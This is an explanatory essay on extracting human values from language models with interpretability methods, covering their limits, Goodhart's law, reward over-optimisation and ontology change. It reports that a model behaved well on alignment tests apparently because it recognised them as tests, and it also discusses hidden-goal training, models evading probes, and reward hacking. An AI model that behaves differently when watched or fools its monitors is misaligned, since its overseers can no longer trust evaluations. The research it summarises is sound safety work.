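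The usual scores wouldn't reveal the gap. On two real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which some part stayed at or near its random starting values. The part-random versions did about as well at producing features that people can interpret (0.87 against 0.90) and at editing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72). Good scores are therefore weak evidence of a correct dictionary. The result doesn't prove that ordinary features are noise, because the part-random versions could still learn. In one of them, each direction only had to keep a cosine of 0.8 with its random start, so a direction of length 1 could still have a component of 0.6 in a direction learned during training.

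Autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that there is no sign of this error disappearing, and that larger autoencoders find concepts in what smaller ones left unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that removing the unexplained part from a circuit severely disrupts the model's behaviour.

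Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine to produce an output. They replace parts of the network with transcoders, sparse substitutes whose features people can read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that with the substitutes fully in place, the model's top prediction matches the original's on only about half of prompts. Researchers can make the match exact for any single prompt by adding correction terms, but these just contain whatever the readable features missed. The method also freezes the attention patterns, which determine what each token takes from earlier ones, so it doesn't explain them. For a story where a woman lies to a murderer about where her friend is hiding, a traced circuit might show features for lying and for protecting a friend without showing how the model connected the two.

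Complete understanding is much further off. In *AlgZoo* (2026), the Alignment Research Center counts a network as explained when someone can work out its accuracy from its structure instead of running it on examples, and the explanation relies on no more coincidences than training put into the network. Its researchers more or less managed this for a network with 32 parameters. They could not do it for a network with 432 parameters, which picks out the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do, but most of the others have too many strong connections to interpret.

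Extracting values requires understanding only one part of a model, which makes the task easier. But a commenter on Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) points out that a fully reliable answer to any question about a model has to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in it. Someone who has found a representation of fairness can't be sure it is the model's whole concept of fairness if most of the model is still unexamined.

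### Whether the model uses what researchers find

Researchers usually test whether a circuit produces a behaviour by disabling the rest of the model and checking whether the behaviour remains. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter test of whether the circuit also makes the model's mistakes. Many circuits closely reproduced the model's correct answers but not most of its errors, so they may compute those answers differently from the full model.

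This matters for values, even though nobody wants to extract a model's mistakes. The reason to trust an extracted function on a new case is that the model learned something from an enormous amount of human writing. If the circuit works differently from the model, what the model learned doesn't support the circuit's output on that case.

There may also be no single circuit to find. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes research in which several distinct circuits, or combinations of features, do the same job. When researchers disable one part of a network, another may also take over, making the disabled part look unimportant. Someone who disabled a model's representation of cruelty and saw no change in its moral judgments couldn't conclude that the model had never used it.

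Results are better for networks designed to be readable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) studies a network trained on simple children's stories. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network gives "eat" a probability of 98%. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced the full network's behaviour with a faithfulness score of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The median circuit had 12 neurons. This is an advance in rigour, but predicting the next word in a children's story is a much simpler task than judging whether a hungry person may steal food.

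### Unfamiliar inputs

Probes tend to score best on data like their training data. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained a probe to detect false claims in a model's long answers. On validation data, it scored a random false claim higher than a random true one 94% of the time. They then fixed the cut-off and ran the probe in realistic conditions, on text that a further-trained version of the model was producing. About 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of the false claims. These figures measure different things from the validation score, so they don't show how much the probe got worse, but they do show that a probe with a high validation score can still miss nearly half of the false claims.

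Steering vectors have a similar problem. Barez and colleagues note that a vector which reduces toxic language on a standard test may fail on new slang or in another language, without any sign that it has failed. Google DeepMind's researchers found that probes built on sparse autoencoder features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, contrary to their expectations.

A function that represents human values would have to be unusually robust, because people would want to use it on plans that nobody has considered before. Researchers can partly test this by leaving whole areas of life out of the texts they use to extract it. For example, they could find an honesty direction in texts about courts and families, then try it on medicine, diplomacy and online games. If it worked in nine such areas, it would probably work in a tenth, but this would be weaker evidence that it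 would work on a plan that depends on technology nobody has invented.

### Checking the answer without having it

One way to check an extraction method is to put a known answer into a model and see whether the method finds it. In a 2025 experiment, one group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other groups who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Google DeepMind's researchers admire the experiment but caution that the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the successes amounted to a clever text search.

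Researchers could test an extraction method by inventing a society that cares twice as much about hospitality as about honesty, training a model on the society's letters and court records, and having a separate team use the method to estimate the ratio. An estimate far from two to one, such as five to one, would count against the method. A correct estimate would support it only for values simple enough to invent, and real values are more complicated.

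Prediction is a second check, because someone who understands a representation should be able to say beforehand what changing it will do. Suppose researchers list 25 of 100 new dilemmas that they expect a model to judge differently once they remove its care direction. If 20 judgments change and 18 of those were on the list, the researchers have understood something about the representation, whether or not the model's judgments are good.

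The names people give to features also need checking. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had AI agents write examples that should or shouldn't activate a feature, test them, and revise the feature's description. A revised description beat the first attempt for 64 to 83% of features, depending on which model did the work. One feature was originally labeled as knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but it activated mainly on informal French. For another, the revisions never settled on a single meaning.

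*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) warns that language model agents may recall published explanations of well-known circuits instead of working them out. An agent that labels value features has certainly encountered Schwartz's ten values, and it might sort whatever it finds into those ten.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

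Shortfalls like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give up on complete reverse-engineering and announce a "pragmatic" approach in December 2025. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and at first measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations from a few features. It later decided that this measure had taught it little, because nobody could say what a given amount of error meant in practice.

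Trying the autoencoders on actual tasks was more informative. Neel Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says they are good at suggesting unexpected explanations. But when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors work better than the autoencoders.

The example the team uses most comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour at all in a set of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test", which they had computed from a single pair of prompts, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They didn't need to understand the rest of the model. (The direction might itself have contained something that encouraged bad behaviour, which the team considers possible but unlikely.)

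The team now chooses problems that it can test on current models and tries the simplest methods first. It also gives a more hopeful reason for the change: models are now capable enough to show behaviours that safety researchers could previously only theorise about. It still considers complete reverse-engineering one of several approaches that might succeed. A commenter on the announcement objects that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Darwin could not have planned his by asking what would be useful within ten years.

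Someone who wants to extract a value that people can already recognise, such as honesty, should probably follow the team's advice and spend their time on a good set of labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders remain better for finding values that nobody has thought of.

Others still pursue the ambitious aim. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works, which gives no warning of when it will break again. He reports that explanations have become much simpler. A well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. His group now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in new, sparse models trained for this purpose, not in existing ones. Gao also says that every existing method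 scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he can think of, which he takes as a sign that there is plenty of room for measurable progress.

The Alignment Research Center continues its work on tiny networks, and Goodfire says in *on optimism for interpretability* that it expects to build frontier systems that people can understand. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed the field in November 2026, conclude that interpretability is unlikely to be a complete solution and should work alongside other safeguards. They add that it doesn't show what a model ought to value.

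### Choosing the best of 1,000 options

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people, or machines, aim at it. This happens even when the errors are small and innocent. Suppose an AI has 1,000 plans whose true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An extracted function scores each plan with an independent error that follows the same curve:

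score = true value + error

The AI picks the plan with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. True value and error contribute equally to the differences between scores, so on average half of a high score is error, and the winner is worth only about 2.3. Other error sizes give these results:

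| Standard deviation of the error | Winner's score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

As the function becomes less accurate, its top-ranked plan gets a higher score. Choosing by an inaccurate score is still better than choosing at random, which would give an average of 0.

That reassurance no longer holds if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose one error in 10 is larger than 10, one in 100 is larger than 100 and one in 1,000 is larger than 1,000, and half of the errors are overestimates. Among 1,000 plans, the largest overestimate will typically be several hundred, while the true values range from about −3 to 3. The plan with the highest estimated value is then almost always the one with the largest overestimate, and its true value averages less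 than 0.01. Searching through a million plans would do no better.

Leaving a value out can be worse than choosing at random. For example, a care home might divide 100 staff hours a week between safety checks and keeping the residents company, where the true value of a split is √safety + √company. If the home now spends 20 hours on safety and 80 on company, the value is 4.5 + 8.9 = 13.4. If an extractor found only safety, maximizing the extracted function would move all 100 hours there, and the true value would fall to 10. If it found both, the best split would be 50 and 50, worth 14.1. The function that includes only safety has no error about safety, so all the harm comes from what it omits. This is why the rare features that autoencoders miss matter so much.

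### Experiments with learned rewards

The classic experiment on over-optimisation dates from 2022. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then selected or trained replies to score highly on the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising. The large model's score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. When they picked the best of *n* replies, a simple formula fitted the results:

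true score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the replies from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the imitation. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the true score peaks at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. Selecting from more replies than that lowers the true score. Larger imitations and more training data postponed the decline.

In the bell-curve example, by contrast, the true value never falls, no matter how many plans there are. The results probably differ because real errors aren't independent of quality. If a reward model overrates confident replies, selecting for its errors produces false confidence, which is bad in itself.

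Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when errors are heavy-tailed, a system can reach an arbitrarily high score without becoming any more useful, even under the usual penalty for departing from its original behaviour. The errors in the real reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, although a more capable system might find large errors that their search did not.

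Researchers have more recently begun to study whether representations taken from inside a model hold up better, and Prasad and colleagues provide the best evidence so far. They used probes as the reward for training Google's Gemma 3 12B to retract or correct its own false claims. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model. If they had read the activations of the model in training, it could have learned to evade the probes by changing its activations instead of fixing its claims.

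The reward remained reliable over 360 training steps. The corrections kept improving, as judged by a separate grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search, and the finished system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the model making fewer false claims initially, and most of the rest depended on the probes flagging claims while it wrote. The researchers also checked for some obvious ways the model could have cheated. For instance, the trained model made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't just become vaguer.

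They tested selection as well as training. Quality kept rising as they used probe scores to choose the best from larger sets of corrections, up to 256. At 256, the probes beat the same model's stated judgments of its own corrections by nearly 15 percentage points. The model's activations evidently contained information about which corrections were good that it couldn't report when asked. This suggests that an extracted value function might be more accurate than a model's answers to direct questions. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with the probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search, so developers have a strong incentive to use internal representations this way.

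This was a favourable case, however, because a grader with web search can check most factual claims and so give the probes good labels to learn from, whereas nobody can look up whether a plan is good. Prasad and colleagues also compared their probes with a model's stated judgments, not with a conventional reward model under the same pressure, so their results don't show that internal representations resist over-optimisation better than a reward model does. They accept that further training might eventually teach a model to fool the probes. Because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, the model being trained can fool them only through what it writes, but a very capable model might still write things that mislead the frozen copy.

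### When the model's concepts change

A function that is accurate today can lose its meaning when the model it came from is trained further. In the mildest case, the model keeps a concept but represents it with a different direction. Suppose further training rotates the toy network's space by 90 degrees, so that the honesty direction changes from (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The old direction now gives honesty a score of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so it no longer separates honest texts from others. Researchers would have to find the direction again. This may be unnecessary after light training, since Prasad and colleagues' reward probes worked equally well on activations from the original model and the trained one.

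Ontology change is harder. It happens when an old concept no longer matches any of the variables a mind uses to describe the world, as happened to "bad air" once doctors knew about germs. The concept of being alive changed in this way in the twentieth century. For most purposes, a person had been alive if their heart was beating and they were breathing, and a brain without circulation soon stopped working. Ventilators then allowed a heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working.

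Suppose an extracted function gives 10 points for keeping someone alive, and the model later replaces "alive" with two variables, *c* for circulation and *b* for brain function. In every old case both are 1 or both are 0, so any function of this form fits perfectly:

*U* = 10(*wc* + (1 − *w*)*b*), with *w* between 0 and 1

For a patient on a ventilator whose brain has stopped working, *c* is 1 and *b* is 0, so *U* is 10*w*, which could be anywhere from 0 to 10. Doctors knew all the relevant biology, but it didn't settle the matter. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that such patients should count as dead, and its reasons included the burden on families and the need for organs to transplant. Some religious communities still disagree.

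One proposed remedy is to keep the old model and have it judge descriptions of new situations, as Prasad and colleagues do with their frozen copy. But its output would depend on which facts the description included. It might classify the patient as alive if the description included his warmth and heartbeat, and as dead if it included the fact that he will never think or feel again. In a 2011 paper on ontological crises, Peter de Blanc proposed automatically matching states in the old model with states in the new one that lead to similar results. But a patient on a ventilator doesn't speak or eat like a living person or decay like a dead one, so this method could match his state with either "alive" or "dead."

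Another approach is for the AI to keep every value of *w* that fits the old cases and ask people whenever those values lead to different decisions. This seems the most sensible remedy for cases like the ventilator, provided the AI has time to ask and people can understand the question. Good interpretability tools would help, since they could show, before anyone relied on a function, that one of its inputs had split into two. Ontology changes may also be rare for the things people care about most. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a better model of the world will usually still contain concepts like friends, pain and promises.

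### How much error each use can tolerate

The extraction can have the most errors and still be useful when it serves as a draft for moral philosophers, because nobody acts on it until someone has read it and agreed. It could omit several values, and philosophers might learn something from the omissions.

A check on plans can make a fair number of mistakes and still be useful, as long as other safeguards make different ones. If two checks each miss 20% of harmful plans independently, only 4% get past both, but 20% still do if the checks miss the same plans. Two value functions extracted from models that learned from the same text may well share their mistakes, so the second check should probably be quite different, such as a human reviewer or a simulation of the plan's physical effects.

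An extracted function needs to be considerably better if it is used as a training reward, and developers need to stop training in time. The experiments from 2022 suggest tracking a second, more expensive measure of quality and ending training when that measure stops improving. In the town with the lead pipes, the second measure would have to include a test of the water, because a survey of residents would miss the lead, as the reward does.

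A planner with the function as its permanent goal can tolerate very little error, because it picks the top-scoring plan, as in the 1,000-plan example, but from far more plans and with nobody to stop it. The extraction would have to meet all four requirements to a standard that present tools don't approach for any of them. Developers could reduce the demand by making the planner less thorough. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, suggested systems that choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the example with heavy-tailed errors, a random plan from the top tenth is worth about 0.2 on average, compared with almost nothing for the top-scoring plan. With bell-curve errors it is worth about 1.2 instead of 2.3, so developers who trusted their function would be tempted to go without this protection.
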